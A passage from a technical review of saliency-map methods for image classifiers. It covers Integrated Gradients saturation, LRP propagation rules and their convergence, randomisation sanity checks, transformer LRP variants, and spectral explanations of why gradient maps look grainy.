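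In trained networks, the saturated part of the path can also dominate the result. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, split the path where the score first exceeds 90% of its total rise and computed a separate map for each part on 2,500 ImageNet images.

| Network | Average position of the split on the path | Size of the later map relative to the earlier one | Similarity of the full map to the earlier map | Similarity of the full map to the later map |
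|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.5 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.8 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.7 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

A map's size here is the square root of the sum of its squared scores, and the similarity between two maps is their cosine, which is 1 when they are proportional. The later map is larger than the earlier one, even though its scores add up to only a tenth of the total rise. This is possible because large positive and negative scores can cancel when added. For example, 50 and −49 add up to 1.

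Miglani and colleagues describe the later maps as noisier, and their example images support this, but they did not measure map frequency. Their results show that gradients from the flat part of the path dominate Integrated Gradients. The claim that those gradients cause its grain rests on visual inspection. When they stopped at the split, the maps looked cleaner and did better in a pixel-removal test on all three networks.

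### What the formal results prove

Two theoretical papers connect the gradient and perturbation families, and both weaken the idea that querying only the output makes a map smooth.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, study SmoothGrad and a version of LIME, a method that runs a model on altered inputs and fits a simpler model to the results. Their version, C-LIME, adds Gaussian noise to the input, records the outputs and fits a linear model by least squares. It leaves out LIME's distance weighting and its preference for few features. They prove that, with unlimited samples and the same noise, the two methods give identical scores:

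$$\mathbb{E}_a\big[\nabla f(a)\big]=\Sigma^{-1}\operatorname{Cov}\big(a,f(a)\big),\qquad a\sim\mathcal{N}(x,\Sigma)$$

SmoothGrad uses gradients and C-LIME does not, but their attributions converge in the limit. Black-box access alone therefore cannot explain why Occlusion and RISE maps look clean.

RISE also relies on a covariance between the output and the random changes, but it has no counterpart to the formula's $\Sigma^{-1}$. If neighbouring pixels vary together, the covariance blurs their effects into each other, and $\Sigma^{-1}$ undoes the blur. A regression on RISE's masks could in principle do the same for a linear classifier, but 8,000 masks cannot determine 50,176 separate weights, so the fine detail cannot be recovered.

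Scoring pixels separately without gradients generally takes a lot of computation. The number of samples that Agarwal and colleagues prove sufficient grows slightly faster than the number of inputs for C-LIME, but only with the logarithm of the number of inputs for SmoothGrad. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. In experiments on data from areas such as finance and online shopping, both methods needed fewer samples than these bounds, and SmoothGrad still converged faster. Grouping pixels is the obvious way to reduce the computation.

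Agarwal and colleagues also prove that the shared map changes only gradually from one image to a similar one. A map that is stable in this way can still be grainy. The raw gradient of the linear chessboard classifier, for example, is the same for every image and is as grainy as a map can be.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) proves that eight methods, including the raw gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Occlusion, fit a linear model to the classifier around the image. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use and how they measure the error. SmoothGrad matches the classifier's gradients under Gaussian noise, and becomes the raw gradient as the noise shrinks to zero. Occlusion matches the classifier's outputs as it switches features on and off. RISE, LRP and Grad-CAM are not among the eight.

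Their "no free lunch" theorem follows from this. However well a linear explanation fits one set of altered inputs, its error on some other set is at least the distance between the classifier and the best linear model. For a classifier that is far from linear, no single map can be accurate for both tiny changes and full removals. The theorem does not rank the two kinds of change, so it cannot settle which map to trust. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that common explanations reveal little about a classifier unless the user can already assume that it is robust or simple in some way.

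Han and colleagues also point out that on-or-off changes can miss a pixel's effect. If the score is $\sin(wx)$ and $wx$ equals $\pi$, the score is 0 whether the pixel is present or removed, so occlusion measures no effect, however much the score changes in between. In the earlier toy classifier with the sine term, the same insensitivity helps, because removing a pixel skips the wiggles between the two values.

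Unlike the gradient, perturbation methods make large changes to the input, which skip over high frequencies in the classifier's function, and they change wide patches at once, which removes high frequencies from the map. Muzellec and colleagues measured low frequencies in perturbation maps, but wide patches and coarse masks would produce these on almost any classifier, so they are not evidence that the decision depends on broad regions.

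### Smaller windows and unnatural images

Shrinking the patches brings back finer structure, as expected if the patches create the smoothness. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of the same image with grey squares of several sizes and found that the map concentrated on the main subject only with the larger squares. With one-pixel patches, Occlusion on a linear model is exactly gradient × input. On a deep network, it still measures the effect of fully removing each pixel, but it needs 50,176 runs for one image and misses evidence that is also present in neighbouring pixels.

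RISE behaves similarly as its grid becomes finer. The master's thesis *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) reports that grids with fewer than about 6 cells per side converge quickly but give coarse maps, while grids with more than about 12 give noisy maps unless the number of masks exceeds 10,000. Small cells also make it less likely that one mask shows or hides a whole feature. The usual grid has 7 or 8 cells per side, between these limits, so standard RISE maps are smooth partly because finer grids would take more computation.

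More masks reduce sampling error, but they may not remove all the noise, because the masked images are unnatural. Blacking out half of a photograph's pixels at random creates many sharp contrasts that no camera produces. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a score may fall after such edits because the network never saw anything like them in training. Finer masks add more edges, so some of the fine structure in a high-resolution perturbation map could be the network's reaction to the mask.

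Researchers have tried several ways to make the edits less disruptive. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, describe three fills: zeros, a blurred copy of the image, and random values with the image's mean and variance. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) keeps the RISE masks but adds a second weight to each masked image, based on how closely it resembles normal data. Samek and colleagues mention filling the hole with content from a generative model. A realistic fill avoids sharp edges but can restore the evidence that was removed. If the generative model replaces missing fur with plausible fur, the fox score barely drops and the map understates how much the fur mattered.

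## Analysis and randomisation tests: why some LRP maps look clean

The clean look of some LRP maps must come from the rule that divides each neuron's relevance (its share of the output score) among the neurons that feed into it, because LRP doesn't cover any of the image with patches or masks. The original rule gives maps as grainy as gradient × input. Other rules reduce the influence of negative contributions and give cleaner maps, but researchers disagree about whether this removes noise or information.

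### The propagation rules

In the formulas below, $z_{jk}=a_jw_{jk}$ is what input $j$ contributes to neuron $k$. A superscript + keeps positive values and sets the rest to zero, and a superscript − does the same for negative values. The basic rule, also called LRP-0, divides relevance in proportion to these contributions. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum, and becomes the basic rule when ε is zero:

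$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{z_{jk}}{\varepsilon+\sum_{j'}z_{j'k}}R_k$$

The γ-rule gives positive weights extra influence:

$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_j(w_{jk}+\gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_{j'}a_{j'}(w_{j'k}+\gamma w_{j'k}^+)}R_k$$

The αβ-rule handles positive and negative contributions separately, with $\alpha-\beta=1$:

$$R_j=\sum_k\left(\alpha\frac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'}z_{j'k}^+}-\beta\frac{z_{jk}^-}{\sum_{j'}z_{j'k}^-}\right)R_k$$

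With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, the αβ-rule becomes the z⁺-rule, which ignores negative contributions. The γ-rule approaches the z⁺-rule as γ goes to infinity, a known result that *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) restates.

A neuron with two inputs of 1, weights of 3 and −2, and no bias has an output of 1. Its relevance is also 1.

| Rule | First input | Second input | Sum |
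|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| ε, with ε = 1 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| αβ, with α = 2 and β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| γ, with γ = 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| z⁺ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Drop in output when the input is removed | 1 | −2 | −1 |

The table uses an unrealistically large ε to make its effect visible. All the other rules pass on exactly the relevance they receive. LRP's developers call this conservation and present it as a main advantage of the method, but it cannot show which rule is right, because dividing the relevance equally among all inputs would conserve it too.

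The last row shows the effect of removing each input if the neuron has a ReLU. Removing the first input lowers the output from 1 to 0, and removing the second raises it to 3. The basic rule matches this effect for the second input but overstates it for the first. The z⁺-rule matches it for the first input but does not show that the second lowers the output.

The cancelling scores matter for grain because adjacent pixels often feed the same neuron with opposite weights, for example in an edge detector. Suppose there are two layers in which every neuron has activation 1 and receives input from the three neurons below it with weights 2, −3 and 2. Under the basic rule, a relevance of 1 at a single neuron becomes 2, −3, 2 one layer down and 4, −12, 17, −12, 4 two layers down. Under the z⁺-rule, it becomes 0.5, 0, 0.5 and then 0.25, 0, 0.5, 0, 0.25. The z⁺ scores still alternate, so positive scores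 do not guarantee a smooth map. But they can never add up to more than the original relevance, while the basic rule's positive and negative scores grow with every layer.

### Why the basic rule gives gradient × input

In a ReLU network, the basic rule gives the same map as gradient × input, as Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) showed in *Not Just A Black Box*. The proof works backwards from the output.

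1. At the output, the relevance is the class score $f$. The derivative of the score with respect to itself is 1, so relevance equals activation times gradient.
2. Suppose the same is true in some lower layer, so that $R_k=a_k\,\partial f/\partial a_k$. Write $z_k$ for the total input to neuron $k$, including its bias. The basic rule then gives
$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_jw_{jk}}{z_k}\,a_k\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k}$$
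3. If neuron $k$ is active, the ReLU leaves its input unchanged, so $a_k=z_k$ and the two cancel. If it is inactive, its relevance is zero and it passes nothing down. The ordinary gradient through an inactive ReLU is also zero.
4. The remaining terms are the chain rule multiplied by $a_j$:
$$R_j=a_j\sum_{k\text{ active}}w_{jk}\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k}=a_j\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}$$
5. Repeating the step down to the pixels gives $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$.

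Max-pooling does not break the equality, because both methods pass everything to the position with the largest value.

The result is exact if the denominators include the biases and ε is negligible. With a larger ε, each active neuron passes on only the fraction $a_k/(a_k+\varepsilon)$ of its relevance. At ε = 0.01, a neuron with activation 1 passes on 99% and one with activation 0.01 passes on half. The ε-rule therefore weakens the signal through barely active neurons, which may make the map slightly less grainy. It treats positive and negative contributions alike, however.

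The equality also shows that division by sums close to zero, a common explanation for noisy LRP maps, cannot be the cause when the denominators include the biases, because step 3 cancels every denominator. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Nyiri and Gibaru, 2025) attributes the noise to this division, but its formula leaves the bias out of the denominator. A neuron whose inputs nearly cancel can then still be active because of its bias, and dividing by the sum of the inputs produces a huge score. The explanation may be right for that version of the rule, but it does not explain the grain in gradient × input, which involves no division.

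If an LRP map looks cleaner than gradient × input, the rule that produced it differs from the basic rule in some important way. This fits the earlier measurements, in which LRP maps that probably came from the ε-rule were about as rough as raw gradients.

### The γ-rule as a smoothed gradient

Samek and colleagues argue that the γ-rule smooths the gradient inside the network, much as SmoothGrad does by averaging over noisy images. They write each neuron's relevance as its activation times a factor, $R_j=a_jc_j$. Under the basic rule, $c_j$ is simply the gradient. Substituting this form into the γ-rule gives

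$$c_j=\sum_k(w_{jk}+\gamma w_{jk}^+)\;g_k\;c_k,\qquad g_k=\frac{\max\left(0,\sum_{j'}a_{j'}w_{j'k}\right)}{\sum_{j'}a_{j'}(w_{j'k}+\gamma w_{j'k}^+)}$$

where the sums count the bias as an extra input with activation 1. The ordinary chain rule has the same form, but with the plain weight $w_{jk}$ and a gate $g_k$ that is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one.

The difference is easiest to see by writing $p$ for the neuron's total positive input and $n$ for the size of its total negative input:

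$$g=\frac{\max(0,\,p-n)}{(1+\gamma)p-n}$$

Suppose $p$ is 3 and $n$ rises from 2.9 to 3.1, so that the neuron switches off. The gate in the chain rule jumps from 1 to 0, while the γ-rule's gate with γ = 1 falls only from about 0.03 to 0. A neuron close to its threshold contributes little under the γ-rule, so switching it on or off hardly changes the map. With γ = 0, the formula reduces to the chain rule's abrupt gate.

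This shows that the factors $c_j$ change gradually when the image changes, but not yet that the map changes gradually from pixel to pixel. In a convolutional layer, adjacent neurons apply the same weights to overlapping patches of the layer below. If their inputs are similar, their gradual gates will be similar too, whereas abrupt gates could be on for one neuron and off for its neighbour. The γ-rule should therefore remove some grain, though we can't tell how much from the formula alone.

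Besides changing the gate, the γ-rule replaces each weight $w_{jk}$ with $w_{jk}+\gamma w_{jk}^+$, which doubles positive weights when γ = 1. Samek and colleagues acknowledge that the result is a gradient biased towards positive values and compare it to Guided Backpropagation. The analogy with SmoothGrad is weaker for this change to the weights, because the smoothing argument does not provide a function whose exact gradient the γ-rule computes.

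With rules chosen layer by layer, Samek and colleagues' LRP maps compressed to less than a third the file size of Integrated Gradients maps on VGG-16 and about half on ResNet-50. Their derivation supports the idea that the gradient exaggerates small effects, since the γ-rule mainly dampens neurons near their thresholds. But it also shows that some of the cleanness comes from giving less weight to evidence against the class, which is unrelated to small effects.

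### How positive rules lose the class

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) argue in *When Explanations Lie* that if a rule passes on only positive relevance, the map can stop depending on the class it is supposed to explain. Under the z⁺-rule, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, so the whole backward pass is a product of such matrices. They prove that a long product of these matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix under certain conditions, including that the matrices converge to a limit with no all-zero column and no two columns at right angles.

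A rank-1 matrix turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. If the layers near the image have converged to such a matrix, the layers above them, which distinguish one class from another, can change only the map's overall size and sign, not its pattern.

A toy network shows why. Suppose every layer has two neurons and passes relevance down through the matrix

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.4\\0.2&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

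The relevance vectors start as (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". One layer down, they are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6), which are still easy to tell apart. Five layers down, they are about (0.67, 0.33) and (0.66, 0.34).

Now allow negative entries, as the basic rule does:

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\-2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix also conserves relevance, because each column sums to 1. After five layers, "cat" gives (683, −682) and "dog" gives (−341, 342). The classes remain distinct, but the two scores in each vector are large and almost cancel. Mixing positive and negative relevance can preserve information about the class, but it can also produce the large opposite scores that make a map look grainy.

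Convolutions slow the convergence. With 1 by 1 kernels, relevance stays at the same position, so convergence happens separately at each one. Larger kernels overlap and spread relevance to neighbouring positions. The last convolutional layers of ResNet-50 work on a 7 by 7 grid, where a few successive 3 by 3 convolutions are enough to connect most positions.

### Tests of the convergence argument

Sixt and colleagues tested their prediction on 200 images for each of three networks: VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, and a small network with four convolutional and two dense layers, trained on the CIFAR-10 collection of tiny photographs. They used three tests:

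- They compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class.
- They replaced the network's weights with random values, starting at the last layer and working down, and checked how much the map changed.
- They fed two random relevance vectors into an upper layer and tracked their cosine similarity on the way down, to see how closely they aligned.

The first two tests used SSIM, a structural similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. In the first test, methods that converged scored very close to 1, meaning that the chosen class made almost no difference. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In the third test, the relevance vectors reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 for nearly every method that modifies the backward pass. The exceptions were the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT, and the αβ-rule with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly on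 VGG-16. Convergence occurred even in the small six-layer network, where the median similarity under the z⁺-rule was above 0.999999.

Sixt and colleagues applied the z⁺-rule to VGG-16 using a photograph of a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, and it produced almost the same map for both classes. After rescaling the maps to run from 0 to 1, they found an L1 difference (based on absolute pixel differences) of only 0.000371. The map may mark features that matter for recognising animals, but it does not explain why the network gave a high score to "cat" rather than "dog".

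DeepLIFT serves as a control because it tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets each influence the other at every layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, the modified version converged as their theory predicted. The loss of class information is therefore unlikely to come from an unrelated feature of the LRP code.

The αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1, a common choice, still converges even though it allows negative relevance. Sixt and colleagues found that sufficiently large values of α and β prevent convergence but produce rather noisy maps. Increasing α and β enough to restore sensitivity to the later layers therefore also makes the maps grainier. They judged the noise by eye and did not measure map frequency, so the result does not show how much grain comes with a given amount of class information. They also did not test the γ-rule. With a moderate γ, that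 rule still passes on negative relevance, so the proof for non-negative matrices does not show whether it converges.

The problem is easy to miss on standard photographs. Most ImageNet pictures have one main object, and a map of the strongest features will usually highlight that object whichever class the user asks about.

### Guided Backpropagation and random weights

The weight test goes back to Adebayo and colleagues (2018). If a map explains what a trained network has learned, replacing the learned weights with random ones should change it. Their best-known failure was Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradient values at every ReLU on the way back:

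$$r_l=W_l^{\top}\big[M_l\,r_{l+1}\big]^+$$

Here $r_l$ is the signal at layer $l$, $W_l$ is the layer's weight matrix, and $M_l$ removes the signal at neurons that were inactive in the forward pass. Without the +, the equation is the normal chain rule. According to Sarpong and Commey's summary of the finding, the maps stayed visually similar even with random weights.

Some of the published evidence was wrong because of a bug in the original code, which Sixt and colleagues confirmed. The bug made Guided Backpropagation maps look identical even when the randomisation reached the early layers. With the bug fixed, the maps did change once it reached those layers, but randomising the last layer still had no effect on them. Since the last layer turns features into class scores, this alone shows that the map does not explain the choice between classes.

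Nie and colleagues (2018) argue on theoretical grounds that Guided Backpropagation tends to reconstruct the input image instead of explaining the decision. Sixt and colleagues cite this explanation and say it agrees with their own results. The maps contain crisp outlines because the photograph contains them. Judging maps by eye can therefore mislead, because a partial copy of the photograph will look sharp and well placed on the object even if the network relied on something else.

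The z⁺-rule fails for a different reason than Guided Backpropagation, which applies a ReLU to the backward signal. The z⁺-rule is linear in the relevance passed down, so convergence to rank 1 can explain its behaviour. Sixt and colleagues noticed that randomising the last layer sometimes flipped the sign of a z⁺ map but changed little else. Convergence to rank 1 would produce this result, because the last layer could then change only the map's sign and scale.

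These results apply to particular LRP rules. The basic rule passes the weight test because it is gradient × input, but the z⁺-rule fails. Sarpong and Commey list LRP as passing without distinguishing between rules.

### Objections to the randomisation test

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) is a direct reply from a group that includes several of LRP's inventors. It starts from a contradiction between two kinds of tests. Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants do worse than the raw gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients in tests that randomise the weights, but clearly better in tests that blur parts of the image.

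Binder and colleagues ran the blurring test on 1,000 ImageNet images. They replaced the 30 regions with the highest average attribution scores, each 8 or 15 pixels wide, with the same regions from a blurred copy, and tracked the class score. This tests whether a map finds important regions but not which pixels matter within them, so it cannot show whether the fine grain that LRP removes was correct.

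Their first objection is to SSIM. It contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps in a small window, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C_2$ is a constant. If both maps are independent noise, the expected covariance is zero and the factor is small. A method that draws a new random map every time would therefore pass the test with an excellent score. Grainy methods get the same advantage, whatever the source of their grain.

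The second objection is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the layers above cannot respond to it either, so the patch should have low relevance whether those upper layers are trained or random. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16 and randomised the rest. Lake surfaces, skin and grass remained irrelevant in the LRP maps, while outlines and facial features remained prominent.

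Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues prove that, with random weights, a group of weakly active neurons is unlikely to contribute more to a neuron's output than a strongly active group. If the groups are the same size and every strong activation is at least ten times every weak one, the probability is about 3% by their formula. In networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, part of the signal avoids the random weights. Randomising one layer of a ResNet-34 left its class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, so a correct map should have stayed similar too.

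These objections make the test unsuitable for ranking methods by how much their maps change. Binder and colleagues still accept it as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation affects the map at all.

These points do not justify the z⁺-rule, however. The cat and dog maps come from the same trained network, so no random layer can explain their similarity. Noise in other methods may exaggerate the gap in the SSIM comparison, but it does not make two z⁺ maps identical. The third test does not use SSIM. Both classes depend on the same lower-layer features, which may well justify some overlap between their maps, but nearly identical maps cannot show the features that distinguish the classes.

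### Mixing rules by layer

In practice, LRP users rarely apply one rule to a whole network. For VGG-16, Binder and colleagues used the following combination:

1. In the dense layers near the output, they used the basic rule, which keeps the sign of each contribution and so the information about the class.
2. In the convolutional layers, they used the γ-rule, with γ decreasing from 1 in the lower layers to 0.01 in the upper ones.
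3. In the pooling layers, they divided relevance in proportion to the squares of the activations.
4. In the first layer, they used a special rule for inputs with a limited range, such as pixel values.

The third step removes another source of grain. If two positions in a pooling block have activations of 3 and 2.9, the gradient goes entirely to the first. Splitting in proportion to the squared activations, 9 and 8.41, gives the positions about 52% and 48%. This avoids the all-or-nothing routing that Muzellec and colleagues blame for chessboard patterns. A map made with this recipe could look clean because of the pooling rule, the γ-rule or both, and comparing it with a raw gradient does not separate their effects.

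Mixing rules also partly weakens the objection about classes. Sixt and colleagues tested the basic rule in the dense layers with αβ-rules in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, the maps responded to random weights, but the dense layers could only make whole areas stronger or weaker. They could not change which details stood out within an area, because the relevance vectors converged as soon as the αβ-rules applied. On ResNet-50, which has only one dense layer, convergence still affected the whole map.

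A mixed LRP map may therefore point to the right object while its fine structure reveals little about the class. If the map traces a cat's whiskers, those lines may reflect what the lower layers respond to in any photograph with whiskers, so they are weak evidence that the whiskers raised the score for "cat". This result applies to αβ-rules, but the γ-rule that Binder and colleagues use may preserve more information about the class. Images with a known correct answer, discussed in a later section, allow a more direct check.

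### LRP for transformers

Transformers contain operations that the original LRP rules do not cover. An attention layer computes weights that determine how much each part of the image draws on every other part, then multiplies them by a second set of computed values. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) adds rules for these operations. It splits the relevance of each product equally between its two factors, passes relevance unchanged through the normalisation layers, and approximates softmax, the function that produces the attention weights, with a linear function.

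For the ordinary linear layers, they use the ε-rule in language models, where they see no noise, and the γ-rule in vision transformers, where they do see noise. Their experiment on ViT-B-16, a standard vision transformer, shows how much this choice matters. They removed parts of each image, once from most to least relevant and once from least to most, and measured the area between the two class-score curves, where a larger area is better. CP-LRP in the table is an older method that treats the attention weights as constants.

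| Method | Score on ViT-B-16 |
|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.01 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 |
| CP-LRP with the ε-rule | 2.53 |
| CP-LRP with the γ-rule | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP with the γ-rule | 6.19 |

Switching from the ε-rule to the γ-rule raised CP-LRP's score by 3.53, and the new attention rules added only another 0.13. Most of the improvement on images therefore comes from the same preference for positive contributions that cleans up LRP maps on convolutional networks. SmoothGrad did no better than a random ranking, even after Achtibat and colleagues tuned its settings. This suggests that the γ-rule does more than average out noise, despite its resemblance to SmoothGrad. Achtibat and colleagues also warn that accurate maps for vision transformers still depend on adjusting γ, so a user has to choose how much negative evidence to discount.

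More recent work tries to extend LRP to more kinds of network. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches propagation rules to the operations that software records when a network runs, rather than to whole layers. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) reduces the layers of many vision transformers to four types of operation, with one rule each. Its implementation computes gradient × input on a network with altered backward rules, so its maps are still modified gradients.

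HiLRP also describes the trade-off. At γ = 0 the maps are noisy at pixel level, and raising γ cleans them but biases them towards positive contributions. HiLRP sets γ to 0.25 for most layers and to 0.05 in the convolutional layers of one family of networks. It treats this as a choice about visual quality and the balance of signs, not about validity, because relevance is conserved at any γ. But the z⁺-rule also conserved relevance in the worked neuron above, and it gave no score to an input that lowered the output by 2.

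Researchers disagree even about conservation in transformers. In HiLRP's tests, AttnLRP's softmax rule kept only 0.29 of the relevance, compared with 0.82 for the CP-LRP rule. Achtibat and colleagues accept such a loss on purpose. They argue that the constant part of softmax, the equal positive weights it returns when all its inputs are zero, should absorb some relevance. *Revisiting LRP* finds that earlier methods also break conservation by ignoring the signal that encodes where each part of the input is located.

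These failures may not be visible in the maps. When Nishankar and colleagues extended earlier LRP rules to five vision transformers that shrink their internal grids in stages, the total relevance either collapsed to zero deep in the network or grew several times over, but the maps still highlighted the right objects.

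## Analysis: why the gradient of a trained network is rough

In the earlier toy classifier, a ripple too small to matter for the score dominated the derivative. This happens because differentiation multiplies every wave in a function by the wave's frequency. With a slow wave in place of the straight line, the function and its derivative are

$$f(x)=\sin x+0.01\sin(1000x),\qquad f'(x)=\cos x+10\cos(1000x)$$

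The second term is a hundred times smaller than the first in $f$ and ten times larger in $f'$.

Here $x$ is the value of one pixel, so the example concerns function frequency. Explaining a grainy map requires showing that trained networks contain such ripples and that the ripples give neighbouring pixels different scores. Most published work deals only with the first part.

### Kinks in a piecewise-linear function

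A ReLU network computes a piecewise-linear function. It divides the space of possible images into regions, and within each region the same neurons are active and the gradient is constant. At a border a neuron switches on or off, and the gradient jumps. The jump can be large even where the score barely changes. For example, a zigzag with teeth 0.01 high and sides 0.001 wide changes the score by at most 0.01, but its slope alternates between 10 and −10.

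Smilkov and colleagues point out that ordinary training gives no reason to expect derivatives to vary smoothly. They gradually added noise to one photograph, in small steps, until they reached a noisy copy that still looked identical to the original. The classifier was right at every step, but the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of one pixel changed greatly, even relative to the largest derivative in the map. They suggest that such changes are essentially meaningless.

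Smilkov and colleagues offered this explanation as a conjecture, and their plot covers a single pixel in one image, though Agarwal and colleagues call the explanation convincing. Smilkov and colleagues also say SmoothGrad might work for another reason, such as noise affecting some textures more than others. In their examples, SmoothGrad helped most when the object stood against a uniform background.

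Averaging over such swings makes each pixel's score more stable but may not make the map smoother, because the average may differ from pixel to pixel.

### Shattered gradients

*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) found that the gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble white noise more closely as layers are added. The correlation between gradients at different inputs falls exponentially with depth.

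A constructed example shows how depth can have this effect. A small ReLU layer can compute a tent-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as its input goes from 0 to 1. Each further layer of the same kind doubles the number of straight pieces. After ten layers the function has 1,024 pieces whose slopes alternate between 1,024 and −1,024, so an input change of 0.001 is enough to reverse the slope.

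Balduzzi and colleagues found that skip connections weaken the effect, making the correlation decay only sublinearly. ResNet50 has skip connections throughout and still produces grainy gradients, so shattering is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Moreover, they analyzed untrained networks and expect shattering to decrease as a network learns.

Evidence from trained networks does not fit the account well. When Mehrpanah and colleagues varied the depth of small convolutional networks, the spectra of the gradient maps hardly changed. Skip connections slightly increased the high frequencies, and batch normalisation, which rescales the activations in a layer, increased them a lot. They note that their result for skip connections conflicts with the earlier finding. However, their standard networks had only three to five layers, so an exponential effect would have little depth over which to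 grow. The two studies also measure different things, since Balduzzi and colleagues compare gradients between inputs, while Mehrpanah and colleagues compare neighbouring pixels within one map.

### Kim and colleagues' test of truthfulness

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, objected that researchers were building new attribution methods on untested explanations. They list three:

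- The maps are truthful, and the scattered pixels really are crucial to the decision.
- The gradient is discontinuous because of ReLU and max-pooling, and its local variations mean nothing.
- The score has saturated, so pixels that contributed a lot have small gradients.

Kim and colleagues directly tested only the first. They replaced a 10 by 10 corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with random values, then trained a convolutional network on the images. Test accuracy changed little, so the network did not need that corner, but its raw gradients there were still clearly nonzero. They conclude that gradient maps can be misleading, though they add that irrelevant features may not cause all of the noise.

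The network could still respond to changes in the corner even though the corner was irrelevant to the task. The experiment that measured attribution there used the same random patch for all images, so training included no examples of the patch changing and did not push the network's response to such a change toward zero. The gradient may have correctly indicated that changing the patch would move the score. The experiment establishes only that a large gradient at a pixel is not evidence that the pixel helped the network tell one image from another, since a constant patch cannot do that.

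Kim and colleagues propose a fourth explanation, that networks fail to filter out irrelevant features during the forward pass. If a background feature's input to its ReLU is positive, the feature passes through, and the gradient can flow back to the background. On 100 images, they blanked out internal features of either the object or the background. Removing object features reduced the correct class's lead over the next-highest class more than removing background features did. But in the feature maps they inspected, the network seemed to keep both kinds about equally often. They did not count how often each kind is active, and left that to later work.

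They also looked at the gradient layer by layer in Inception v4, an image classifier. Small values in the background at the upper layers grew as repeated multiplication carried them towards the image. Their remedy, RectGrad, stops this growth by passing a gradient back through neuron $i$ only if its activation times its gradient exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$R_i^{(l)}=\begin{cases}R_i^{(l+1)} & \text{if } a_i^{(l)}R_i^{(l+1)}>\tau\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

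With $\tau$ at the 98th percentile of each layer, the maps had much less attribution on the background and less variation between neighbouring pixels. Discarding 98% of the signals at every layer would probably have this effect on many networks, so the clean maps are weak evidence for the explanation.

Unfiltered features could explain why gradients appear in the background, but not why they are grainy. If every background pixel had a gradient of 0.2, the map would highlight the wrong area but still be smooth. The map is grainy only if the repeated multiplication also gives neighbouring pixels different values, as weights of opposite sign did in the small LRP example with 2, −3 and 2.

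### SmoothGrad as a filter

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* generalizes the sine example. It treats the classifier's output as a sum of waves in each pixel's value and proves that the gradient is a high-pass filter, because it multiplies each wave by its frequency. It also proves that averaging over perturbed inputs is a low-pass filter, because the ups and downs of a fast wave cancel.

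SmoothGrad does both. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, a wave $a\sin(kx)$ in the score contributes

$$a\,k\,e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}\cos(kx)$$

to the averaged gradient. The factor $k$ suppresses slow waves and the exponential suppresses fast ones, so SmoothGrad passes a band of frequencies centred on $k=1/\sigma$. In the opening example, noise of 0.001 reduces the fast term from 10 to 6.1 and noise of 0.003 reduces it to 0.11. The slow term stays at almost exactly 1.

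The low-pass theorem is stated for any perturbation, but its proof requires a continuous distribution of pixel values. Gaussian noise meets this condition, but a mask that either keeps a pixel or sets it to zero does not. Such a mask gives each pixel only two possible values, which can fall on a crest and a trough of a wave of any frequency, so high frequencies may not be filtered out. For RISE, the paper's appendix attributes the smoothing to the low resolution of the masks, which affects the spatial frequency of the map rather than how quickly the network's output varies with pixel values.

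A popular variant, SmoothGrad-Squared, squares the gradients before averaging them. This has one clear benefit. If a pixel's value lies at the peak of a bump in the score, the slopes on either side have opposite signs and cancel in an ordinary average, although a change in either direction would lower the score. Squares cannot cancel. For this variant, the paper gives the formula

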